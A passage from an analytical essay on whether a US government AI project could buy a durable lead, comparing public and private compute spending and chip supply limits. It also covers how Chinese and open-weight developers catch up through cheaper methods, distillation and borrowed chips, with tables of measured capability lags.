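| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% |
| Apollo, peak year | 0.4% |
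| AI infrastructure request, fiscal 2027 | 0.14% |
| All AI and drone items in the same request | 0.31% |
| Five technology firms at their 2026 pace | 2.8% |

If Congress had granted the $46 billion in full, AI infrastructure would have received about a third of the share of GDP that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each received at their peaks. Matching that share today would take about $133 billion a year. The five firms already invest about seven times that amount.

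The historical projects are therefore a misleading guide to how much would be enough. Spending 0.4% of GDP put the United States far ahead in the 1940s and achieved a lot in the 1960s because no company was trying to build a bomb or reach the Moon. To match the five firms today, the government would need a sum equal to 86% of the Senate's defence bill, which also has to pay for soldiers, ships and the intelligence agencies. The United States is therefore very unlikely to have a secret state project on the scale of the private ones, since the budget has no room for one.

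Congress could still find the money if it wanted to. Even the Manhattan Project was a tiny part of American war spending, so a country that believes its survival is at stake can spend far more than 2.8% of GDP. Aschenbrenner expects the mood to change in this way and Congress to become willing to spend trillions of dollars. So far, events in 2026 don't support this prediction. The president wanted $46 billion for AI infrastructure during the war with Iran but could not get it, even though the president's party controlled both chambers. Lawmakers were more interested in replacing the missiles used in the war.

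### Who owns the computers

Years of private investment have reduced the share of the world's AI supercomputer capacity held by governments and other public bodies, from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025. These figures come from Epoch AI, which estimated that its data covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total capacity. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but the public share has clearly fallen, because private firms have invested far more than governments since 2019.

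Governments kept buying supercomputers for science and nuclear weapons research, but the public share collapsed because companies bought AI chips much faster. The government's share of chip purchases fell in the same way in the 1960s. The AI Arsenal would slow the decline but could not reverse it, because it would add about 3% of what the five firms spend in a year.

### What China spends

Estimates of Chinese spending are much less reliable. China does not publish a figure for military AI, so outsiders estimate it from the contracts its armed forces announce. In 2021, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 343 such contracts from 2020 and estimated that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. They thought this was roughly comparable to American military spending on AI at the time. The true figure is probably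 much higher now, because the estimate is five years old and announced contracts leave out the most secret work.

China's total military spending sets an upper limit on what its armed forces could spend on AI. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that total at $330 billion to $450 billion, or 40% to 90% more than the official budget. The five American firms spend more than the higher figure in six months, so the Chinese armed forces could not match them even by spending their whole budget on AI.

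The Chinese state spends far more on AI than its military does. Analysts at Bank of America estimated that Chinese capital expenditure on AI would reach $84 billion to $98 billion in 2025, with about $56 billion from government and $24 billion from the large internet companies. If that is right, the Chinese state outspends its leading firms, whereas the American government spends far less than its own. But public and private money are hard to separate in China. State-owned telecoms companies build data centres, local governments subsidise them, and investment funds often announce sums they have not yet raised. A dollar also buys more construction and electricity in China than in the United States, although China has more trouble getting the best chips.

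Chinese spending has probably grown a good deal since 2025. If it has doubled, it is now at most about $200 billion a year, which is still less than the five American firms spend in a quarter. Estimates of Chinese spending would have to be far too low for China to be ahead. American analysts did make errors that large about Soviet missiles, but by overestimating how many the Soviet Union had.

American spending on AI is several times Chinese spending, but almost all of it is private. The US government does not meet the condition of outspending everyone else, and nothing now before Congress would change that. Supporters of a state project can reply that the government need not meet the condition with its own money. It could pool the computing power of several private firms in one project, in which case the firms' shareholders, customers and lenders would have paid for most of the machines.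 The project would have more computing power than any single company, but it would not increase the country's total, and it would take that power away from the firms' existing work.

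## What extra money buys in computing power and time

Whether a state buys new chips or pools the ones that firms already use, the money helps it get ahead only if more computing power brings better models sooner. Some of the money's effect is lost at each step. A project has to find chips for sale and buildings with enough electricity to run them, divide the chips between training and experiments, and use the results to produce a better model.

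### From a budget to a training run

In July 2025 Epoch AI calculated what a very large budget could achieve if the politics went smoothly. It assumed that the US government would spend $244 billion a year for three years, the share of GDP that NASA received in its peak year, and then use all the chips for one training run at the end of 2027. The calculation works like this:

- A dollar bought about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second of an Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of the time.
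- Chips were getting 30% better each year for the same price, so three equal budgets would buy 1 + 1.3 + 1.3² = 3.99 times as much as the first budget alone.
- Hardware would take 80% of the money, which gives 0.8 × 3.99 × 244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second.
- The run would last 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The chips would work at 40% of their rated speed, but using less precise numbers would double that speed.

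The result is 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, nearly 6,000 times the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated that this would be about two years ahead of schedule.

The size of that gain depends on how fast training compute would have grown anyway. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for the model Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. If the record grows fourfold each year from there, it reaches 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in mid-2029, and the project would be a year and a half ahead. Fivefold growth would bring that date forward to around December 2028 and cut the project's lead to a year.

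The acceleration came more from concentrating the chips than from the size of the budget. Epoch AI pointed out that $244 billion a year was in line with what American companies would pay Nvidia for AI hardware anyway, if sales kept growing. Those companies would have spread the chips over many projects. Pooling existing computing power alone would have given the largest project four to five times as much and brought progress forward by about a year.

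Private spending has since made several of the estimate's inputs outdated. Five technology firms now spend nearly as much in a quarter as the project would have spent in a year. Chip performance for the same price has improved by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which is faster than the estimate assumed. The project would have needed 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and expects more than ten in 2027.

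A state project could still concentrate far more chips on one run than any firm has. The planned project would have used the equivalent of 27 million H100s, while the largest known data centre has the equivalent of 1.5 million.

### How many months the money buys

A simple formula converts extra computing power into time. Suppose the leading developer's computing power grows by a factor of g each year, so that after t months it has multiplied by g^(t/12). A project that multiplies its computing power by m today has skipped the time that growth would have taken:

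months gained = 12 × ln(m) ÷ ln(g)

These estimates assume that a firm's computing power grows fourfold a year, roughly as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025. If the government gave the $46 billion the Pentagon has requested to a firm that already spends $200 billion a year, the firm's spending would rise to 1.23 times its current level, and it would gain 1.8 months. If pooling multiplied a firm's computing power by 4.5, the firm would gain 13 months.

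In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing fivefold a year, which makes every gain in time smaller. The multiple for pooling also needs updating. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the five US developers with the most computing power had the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s combined in December 2025. OpenAI had 1.7 million of those, so pooling all five would have given it about 3.5 times as much.

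| What the project does | m | Months gained if g = 4 | Months gained if g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds $46 billion to a firm spending $200 billion | 1.23 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Adds $244 billion to the same firm | 2.22 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Pools the five developers | 3.5 | 10.9 | 9.4 |
| Pools computing by Epoch AI's 2025 multiple | 4.5 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Pools the five developers and stops serving customers | 7.0 | 16.9 | 14.5 |
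| Takes every working AI chip in the world | 9.2 | 19.2 | 16.5 |

The fifth row assumes that OpenAI's even split between research and serving customers in 2025 was typical. A state project could put all the chips into research, but doing so would cut off more than a billion users and lose the revenue that helps pay for the chips. The last row uses a rough estimate of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide at the end of 2025.

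The lead in the last row of the table is still less than two years. Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War requires a lead of two or three years, which would take 25 to 125 times as much computing power as the leading developer has, if computing power grows fivefold a year. A lead that long would have to come from something other than more chips, such as automated research or rivals falling behind for unrelated reasons.

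The months gained can also be expressed as gains in ability. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it rises by just under two points in 1.5 months. That was also the gap between the top two models in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The 9.4 months from pooling would add about 11 points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's best models of August 2025 and April 2026.

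The main assumption behind all these figures is that training compute rises in step with spending. They also leave out hardware the firm bought in earlier years. If the firm spent $118 billion the year before and still uses those chips, another $46 billion adds only 14% to its hardware and gains it about a month. The largest technology firms have been raising their investment by about 70% a year, so to stay equally far ahead, the government would have to increase its contribution to $78 billion in the second year and $133 billion in the third.

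The formula measures progress only in computing power, but ability also depends on methods, which developers improve all the time. A project that gets next year's chips today still has today's methods, so it will probably gain less ability than the number of months suggests, unless the extra chips also help it discover better methods.

If private growth slows, the same amount of extra computing will buy a longer lead. The total power of new AI chips sold is growing only 2.5-fold a year, and the leading developers have grown faster by taking a larger share of it. They have also been training for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of past scaling to longer training runs and expects runs to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. If growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year (g = 2.5), pooling the five developers' computing would gain the project 16 months instead of nine. But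 each month would bring less progress, so the project's lead in ability would be no larger.

### Why each extra dollar buys less

Developers can predict roughly how much a larger training run will help by using scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the size of a run and the quality of the resulting model. AgentWiki credits two papers with establishing them for language models, one by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and one in 2022 about a model called Chinchilla. The usual measure of quality is how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text. This error, L, falls as training compute, C, rises, approximately as a power law:

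L = E + a × C^(−b)

E is the error that would remain with unlimited computing power, and researchers find a and b by experiment. The exponent b is small. If it were 0.05, for example, doubling the computing power used for training would remove about 3% of the error above E. Multiplying it by 1.23 would remove 1%, and pooling the five developers' computing power would remove 6%. Halving the error above E would take about a million times as much computing power.

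Under the power law, a fixed sum buys less improvement as training runs grow. Another $10 million doubles the size of a $10 million run but makes a $1 billion run only 1% larger. The cost of training a leading model has been rising 3.5-fold a year. This does not mean that progress is about to stop, because small improvements in prediction have brought large improvements in what models can do.

Most of the computing goes to work other than the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and used less than 10% of it to train the models it released. The share was 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went to work such as testing ideas, producing artificial training data and training models that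 the companies never released.

More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. If five experiments each take a month and each depends on the one before, the series takes five months even with unlimited chips. The Manhattan Project could pay for every route at once because its methods for producing bomb material were separate. AI developers can do the same with unrelated ideas, but they usually test a method at one size after another before a large run. An Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* said developers want to know a method is right before they commit to a long and costly run.

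Grok 4's developer trained it on more data than anyone had used before, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Transformer reports a suspicion that it lacked improvements in method that other developers had made. GPT-5 used less training compute than OpenAI's previous large model, GPT-4.5, but scored 12 points higher on Epoch AI's combined measure. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's research computing budget nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025. Training compute can therefore fall while spending and ability rise, which complicates any formula that links the three.

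OpenAI got this improvement largely from post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, in which it practises tasks and learns from feedback. Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, cites estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic together divide their computing. Post-training took about 5% in early 2024 and is projected to take 55% by late 2026, while the share for initial training is projected to fall from 67% to 7%.

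This change makes it harder to turn money directly into ability. Post-training needs specialised data and well-designed practice tasks, which take skilled people time to produce. It also uses chips less efficiently, because the model spends much of the time writing out answers. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15% to 35% of their rated speed in initial training and only 5% to 20% when a model learns from practice. At 10%, the chips in Epoch AI's plan would perform about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10²⁹. With fivefold growth a year, that difference would take about ten months to make up.

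OpenAI probably limited post-training for GPT-5 because doing more would have taken time and it was under pressure to release a product. A state project would have no customers to please, so it could wait for a larger training run, although a government that believed it was in a race might not.

### Chips, electricity and researchers

A finished AI chip contains processors, high-bandwidth memory that supplies them with data, and packaging that connects the two. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced processors and also does most of the packaging. Only three companies make the memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

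The four largest designers of AI chips, all American, used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging in 2025, according to Epoch AI. They used only about 12% of advanced processor production, because phones and ordinary computers need such processors too. A government with enough money could therefore have outbid phone makers for processors, but it would have found few buyers outside AI to outbid for memory or packaging.

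Each time manufacturers eased one shortage, another appeared. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) dates the worst packaging shortage to late 2024 and early 2025. Memory then ran short. All three suppliers are effectively sold out, and the shortage will probably last through 2027. Processors are now scarce too. AI chips take just under 60% of TSMC's output from its 3-nanometre process, one of its most advanced, and could take 86% in 2027, according to SemiAnalysis figures in The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. Moving a quarter of the capacity that now makes phone processors to AI would yield about 700,000 more of Nvidia's newest chips, if there were enough memory for them. Once phone makers' capacity has moved to AI, a government will be able to gain little more by outbidding them.

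Advanced processors and packaging were still in short supply in September 2026 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). TSMC is considering charging up to 20% more for packaging, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. The machines TSMC needs for expansion now take up to eight months to arrive, and it has reportedly stopped bargaining over their price to get them on time. Nvidia's current chips also need three to four times as much testing time as the previous generation, and the next ones may need seven times as much.

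Electricity is an easier problem for a government with money. Power plants of more than three gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build, but Epoch AI thought a state project could get the 7.4 gigawatts it needed by claiming power that companies already planned to add. Epoch AI estimated that the plants would cost about $8 billion, or 1% of the three-year budget. The project would still have to build the data centres, which take about two years for sites of a gigawatt or more.

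Researchers are also scarce, and higher pay mostly moves them from one employer to another. In 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered leading researchers very high salaries. The offers helped Meta but didn't give the United States many more researchers. Qian notes that researchers from China made up 36% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. A secret project that hired only people with security clearances probably couldn't hire many of them.

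A crisis over Taiwan might persuade Congress to pay for a state project, but it could also cut off the supply of chips, a risk Epoch AI mentions in its estimate. By contrast, the war that justified the Manhattan Project's budget did not threaten the American steel and machine tools its planners needed.

### What happens when supply is fixed

If manufacturers cannot make more chips, extra money only changes who gets them. Suppose firms are spending $900 billion a year on a fixed number of chips and the government spends another $46 billion. Total spending and the price of a chip both rise by about 5%. The government gets about one chip in twenty, and everyone else gets fewer. The chip companies receive an extra $46 billion, but the country has no more computing power than before.

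The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in 2026 without any state project, and Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI caused the rise by buying so much computing power. Demand for the output of AI models is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce it grows only 3.4-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). A large government order for computing power would add to this pressure. The leading developers might then have to choose between serving customers and doing research, in which case the government would be slowing down the companies it relies on.

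Taking chips from other domestic users can still speed up frontier AI. The five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to other work, such as choosing which advertisements and videos people see. A government could move some of those chips to frontier research by paying more or by ordering suppliers to serve it first. The market already does this to some extent. For example, Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre from its competitor xAI.

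Private developers do not seem to be short of money for now. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's plans that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth. State money might matter more in a few years. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June forecast that five large technology firms would soon be investing more than their businesses brought in. Once the leading developers have taken most of the world's chips, total investment would have to more than double every year to sustain fourfold growth, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. If lenders refused to finance this, a government could step in, but it would need trillions of dollars.

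US intelligence agencies have found that money does not buy chips quickly. In May 2026 the White House approved a secret $9 billion request to buy advanced chips for them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). The agencies could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their secret networks, which lacked the Nvidia chips those versions needed. Congress still had to approve the $9 billion, and officials moved another $800 million from other purposes to get some computing power sooner.

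Even with immediate approval, the agencies would have had to wait, because the chips need a lot of electricity and special liquid cooling, and secret networks need data centres physically separate from commercial ones. Cloud companies cannot quickly convert an ordinary data centre to secret work. In the meantime, the White House let the National Security Agency keep using an Anthropic model that could run on older chips, although the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain threat.

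The agencies had trouble with a purchase that was tiny compared with a state project, and they only wanted to run existing models. This was partly because they had not set aside enough money in earlier years, so their trouble is also an argument for spending early. Los Alamos National Laboratory, by contrast, already had a suitable supercomputer when OpenAI released its o3 model, and could start using the model for secret research.

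Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, used the Los Alamos example in a letter asking Congress to secure a permanent supply of "strategic compute", which he compared to the national oil reserve. OpenAI has an interest in this because it sells the models that would run on these machines. The comparison is also a little misleading. Stored oil keeps its usefulness, but the AI chip performance available for the same money doubles every 1.7 years, so the government would have to keep replacing its reserve. Still, Lehane is right that a government cannot wait for an emergency to order computers that take years to install.

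### How guaranteed orders could increase supply

The supply of chips can grow over several years as manufacturers build more factories, and they will build them sooner if they are confident of selling the output. The best argument for state money is that it can give them this confidence, as orders for the Minuteman missile and the Apollo program did for the first chipmakers.

Manufacturers' caution has contributed to the present chip shortage. The rush to build AI data centres began in late 2022, but TSMC's investment did not exceed its previous record until 2025, according to The Decoder. TSMC had reason to be cautious, because it could have ended up with expensive factories and no customers. A government could have taken on that risk by promising to buy a set number of chips for several years, regardless of demand. This might cost the government little, because it could let private customers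 buy the chips while demand stayed high.

Private buyers have started to offer similar guarantees. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the machines that print the circuits. Tom's Hardware reports that GlobalFoundries will make packaging parts for TSMC in the United States under a five-year, $2 billion contract. TSMC also plans to more than double its packaging capacity in 2027. A state guarantee would have to persuade manufacturers to build more than these customers are already paying for. The same shortages of machines and clean factory space would limit how fast they could build it.

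GlobalFoundries doesn't expect to increase production until the first half of 2028. SemiAnalysis thinks TSMC will need at least two years to catch up with demand, however much it spends. A guarantee that Congress approved in 2027 would therefore probably produce few extra chips before 2029. Aschenbrenner expects a government project to begin in 2027 or 2028. The chips would arrive too late for a project that had to deliver by then, but early enough for a government planning for the next decade.

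Unless the government bought all the extra chips itself, private developers in the United States and allied countries would share the benefit. China would gain much less directly as long as the United States kept it from buying the best chips, so the guarantee might widen the American lead in computing power.

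## How rivals with less money catch up

In June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai released an open-weight model called GLM-5.2. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office that tests AI models, found the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million. The five big American technology firms spend about that much on property and equipment every hour. Z.ai also had its investors' money, but Z.ai clearly had far less to spend than OpenAI.

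A state that buys a lead in AI will keep it only if copying is expensive. Rivals can copy in several ways, each of which still costs them some money.

### Research, staff and cheaper methods

Rivals can learn what is possible from a new model even if its developer publishes nothing about it, much as other countries learned from the bombing of Hiroshima that an atomic bomb could be built. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later.

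Followers can learn from published research which ideas work and skip many experiments that would have failed. This could save them a lot of money, but they still have to pay for experiments of their own. Denain and Wu's estimates imply that for every $1 spent on training released models, MiniMax spent about $3 on other research computing and Z.ai spent more than $7, compared with at least $9 at OpenAI.

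Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. The head of Moonshot AI, another leading Chinese developer, and Tencent's chief AI scientist both returned from the United States. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that these cases are exceptions. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments. This is good evidence against a brain drain, but a laboratory that is behind may need only a few people who know how a method works. DeepSeek had one-twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025.

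Better methods also make any given AI ability cheaper to produce each year. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, or falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Their range for the halving time was five to fourteen months.

DeepSeek's record suggests that better methods still have about the same effect as multiplying training compute by 2.8 each year. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train both R1, in January 2025, and V3.2, in December 2025, but V3.2 scored five points higher on Epoch's index. The best models have been gaining about 14 points a year on that index. If training compute itself grows fivefold a year, better methods should account for about 39% of that gain, or just under five points between the two DeepSeek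 models.

Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than an eightieth of the computing power used for Grok 4, yet Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher six months later. Most of that difference in computing power probably reflects Grok 4's unusual inefficiency and the speculative estimate of its training compute.

These rates give a rough idea of what it costs to follow. The chip performance available for the same money improves by about 50% a year, so the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls by a factor of about 2.8 × 1.5 = 4.2 a year. Meanwhile, the cost of training a leading model rises 3.5-fold. Suppose the leader now pays $1 billion for a training run. A year ago it paid $286 million, and a follower could reproduce that older model today for $68 million. To stay t months behind, a follower needs this share of the leader's current training cost:

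share = (3.5 × 4.2)^(−t/12)

To match the leader's abilities four months later, a follower needs to spend 41% as much as the leader. The share falls to 21% at seven months and 7% at a year. To stay a year ahead, a state would therefore have to spend about 15 times as much as its rival, and to stay two years ahead, more than 200 times as much. These multiples are larger than those based on computing power alone because they assume that the follower can use current methods to match the leader's earlier abilities. They understate what Chinese developers would have to spend, since those developers cannot buy the best chips at market prices, and they leave out the cost of experiments.

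### Open-weight models and distillation

A government that downloads an open-weight model pays for chips to run it and engineers to adapt it, but not for its training. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up about 2.8 terabytes, which would fit in the memory of about 35 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. That hardware would cost roughly $1.6 million at 2025 prices. Serving millions of users would cost far more, but a small ministry could afford to run one copy.

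Companies already use Chinese models on a large scale. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase run them on local servers, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by switching most of its work to a MiniMax model. Its founder said he would use Anthropic's models if cost were no problem. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the software company Cursor built its own coding model on top of a Chinese one.

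People who rely on open-weight models depend on developers to keep publishing them. Alibaba has published the parameters of many of its models but kept those of its larger Qwen 4 model private. If other developers did the same, everyone who adapts their models would be stuck with the last published version.

Distillation can help a follower learn from a model whose parameters are secret. The follower trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, or uses the stronger model to judge the answers its own model gives. The follower still has to build a capable model first, pay for the training and get access to the stronger model.

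On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities", according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. The Chinese government rejected the accusation and said many AI companies use distillation. Distillation can be common and the accusation still true, because the agencies objected to unauthorised access to restricted models rather than to the technique itself.

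How much distillation helps is uncertain. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that since about August to October 2025, Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on one popular index, despite having fewer chips. Distillation might explain this, but so might the fact that leaders have already shown followers what to aim for. *On Kimi K3* (thezvi) concludes that distillation from Anthropic's Claude clearly contributed to Kimi K3 but was far from the full explanation. That seems right, because a company that only copied answers would not have been able to train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model.

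### Stolen models and borrowed chips

A thief who copied a frontier model's parameters would not have to train the model. Unlike the bomb plans that Soviet spies brought home, a stolen model would be the finished product, and one as large as Kimi K3 would fit on a pocket-sized drive. The thief would still need chips to run it, and would fall behind again when the model's owner trained the next one. Theft might not show up in any measured lag, since a government that stole a model would have good reason to keep it secret.

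Chinese developers also use chips they cannot legally buy. Smugglers bring some into China, where buyers pay a premium and cannot count on the manufacturer's support. Renting is simpler, because the chips can stay in another country. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* calls it an open secret that data centres elsewhere in Asia have rented computing power to Chinese companies. A renter avoids the cost of building a data centre but pays for every hour and can lose access suddenly. Z.ai reportedly delayed new models after the US government tightened its rules on renting.

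### How far behind the followers are

Since 2023, every leading model on Epoch AI's index has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

These figures measure how much earlier the leaders first reached a score similar to the follower's. A lag can also be measured forwards, as the time the follower will take to match the leaders' present score. The two can differ a lot when the leaders have just made a big jump. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were eight points behind on average in 2026. At 14 points a year, their developers would need about seven months to gain eight points, although the backward-looking lag was only four months.

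CAISI measures ability with a method from educational testing. It gives each model i an ability θ and each task j a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and scales them so that each extra 400 points of ability multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. In May, CAISI (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800. On a task that the DeepSeek model had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

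CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind, while the tests DeepSeek chose suggested it was two months behind. CAISI is part of a government that is competing with China, so it has an interest in the answer. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and some were private, so DeepSeek could not have trained on those questions. Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher cited in Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, independently found a similar difference, with Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. He thinks Chinese laboratories may be unintentionally tailoring their models to the public tests.

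The lag also depends on the subject. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can hack computer networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a lag near the top of the four-to-seven-month range for Z.ai's next model.

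| Measured by | Models and release date | Abilities tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | General | 7 on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models since January 2026 | General | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General, partly with private tests | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General, partly with private tests | 6 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
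| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | General, on Epoch AI's index | 4.4–5.3 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |

By November, Tom's Hardware predicted Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind if tighter limits on distillation slowed them down. Most of the evidence from 2026 fits a lag of four to eight months.

Comparisons of public models probably understate the American lead, because American developers use their best models internally before releasing them. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. In July, scaling01 projected from the trend that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after the announcement.

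### Why the published gaps disagree

In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the best Chinese models were only 3% behind American ones, down from 15% earlier in the year. A month later, the best American model scored 65 on the Intelligence Index, a combination of tests run by the research firm Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese one scored 47, a gap of 28%. China did not lose that much ground in a month, so the two figures must measure the gap differently.

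The two comparisons used different tests and different models. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's figure came from LiveBench, where a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. The November scores were for newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis (2026) had also rebuilt its index in late October, basing 60% of it on private tests or hidden answers. In the new version, the gap between the best closed and open-weight models widened from 3 points to 12.

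The gap between two models depends on the test, even when both are tested at the same time. In CAISI's results from May, GPT-5.5 scored 100% on a set of mathematics problems and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97%, a gap of 3 percentage points. On a private programming test, the same models scored 78% and 44%, a gap of 34 points. Scores bunch together on easy tests because no model can score more than 100%. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) also warn against measuring every model with a single set of tests, because each test reflects the time when it was made.

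The same gap in points or per cent can also mean a longer or shorter delay, depending on how fast the leaders improve. An 18-point gap represents nine months of progress if the leaders gain two points a month, but only three months if they gain six. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that the model took only 93 days to match an earlier closed American model, although it was still well behind the newest.

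Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on the Intelligence Index in July to ninth by September because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX's AI company had released new models. It also had large weaknesses that its high ranking did not reflect. It was first in the world at writing code for web pages but solved only about 39% of a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which some American models scored close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

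CAISI and AISI found Kimi K3 similarly weak at hacking, which matters more to a military. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that they tested models on 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser. The leading American models used 20 of the flaws to take full control of the target system, and Kimi K3 used none.

### Who can lead, follow or adapt

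These costs divide countries and companies into three rough groups.

| What they can do | What they need | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | About a million advanced chips or more, and tens of billions of dollars a year | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with a few other American firms close behind |
| Follow within a year | Thousands to tens of thousands of chips, and a skilled team | Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and some others |
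| Adapt open-weight models | A few dozen chips and some engineers | Most governments and many companies |

A laboratory can follow the leaders with surprisingly few chips. About 1,700 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could have done the calculations for Kimi K2.5 in 100 days. Newer models need more, and experiments add to the total, but many rich countries could afford enough chips. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three leading American companies and a changing group of dozens in China, so a policy that stopped one Chinese laboratory would leave many others. Companies elsewhere can follow too. In May 2025 the French company Mistral released a model that scored about as high on Epoch AI's index as Anthropic's best model of October 2024.

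Nuclear weapons never had many adapters, because every state that wanted a bomb needed very expensive plants to make uranium-235 or plutonium. The closest equivalent in AI is the huge supply of advanced chips that a country needs to lead. But once a company publishes a trained model's parameters, others can use the model without such a large supply of chips.

### Whether complex technology resists copying

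Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that advanced weapons have become harder to imitate. Before the First World War, Germany needed only a few years to build battleships comparable to Britain's revolutionary *Dreadnought*. China has found it much harder to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, despite extensive spying. The F-22 entered service in 2005, and China's J-20 followed in 2017, at first with engines that fell short of what its designers wanted.

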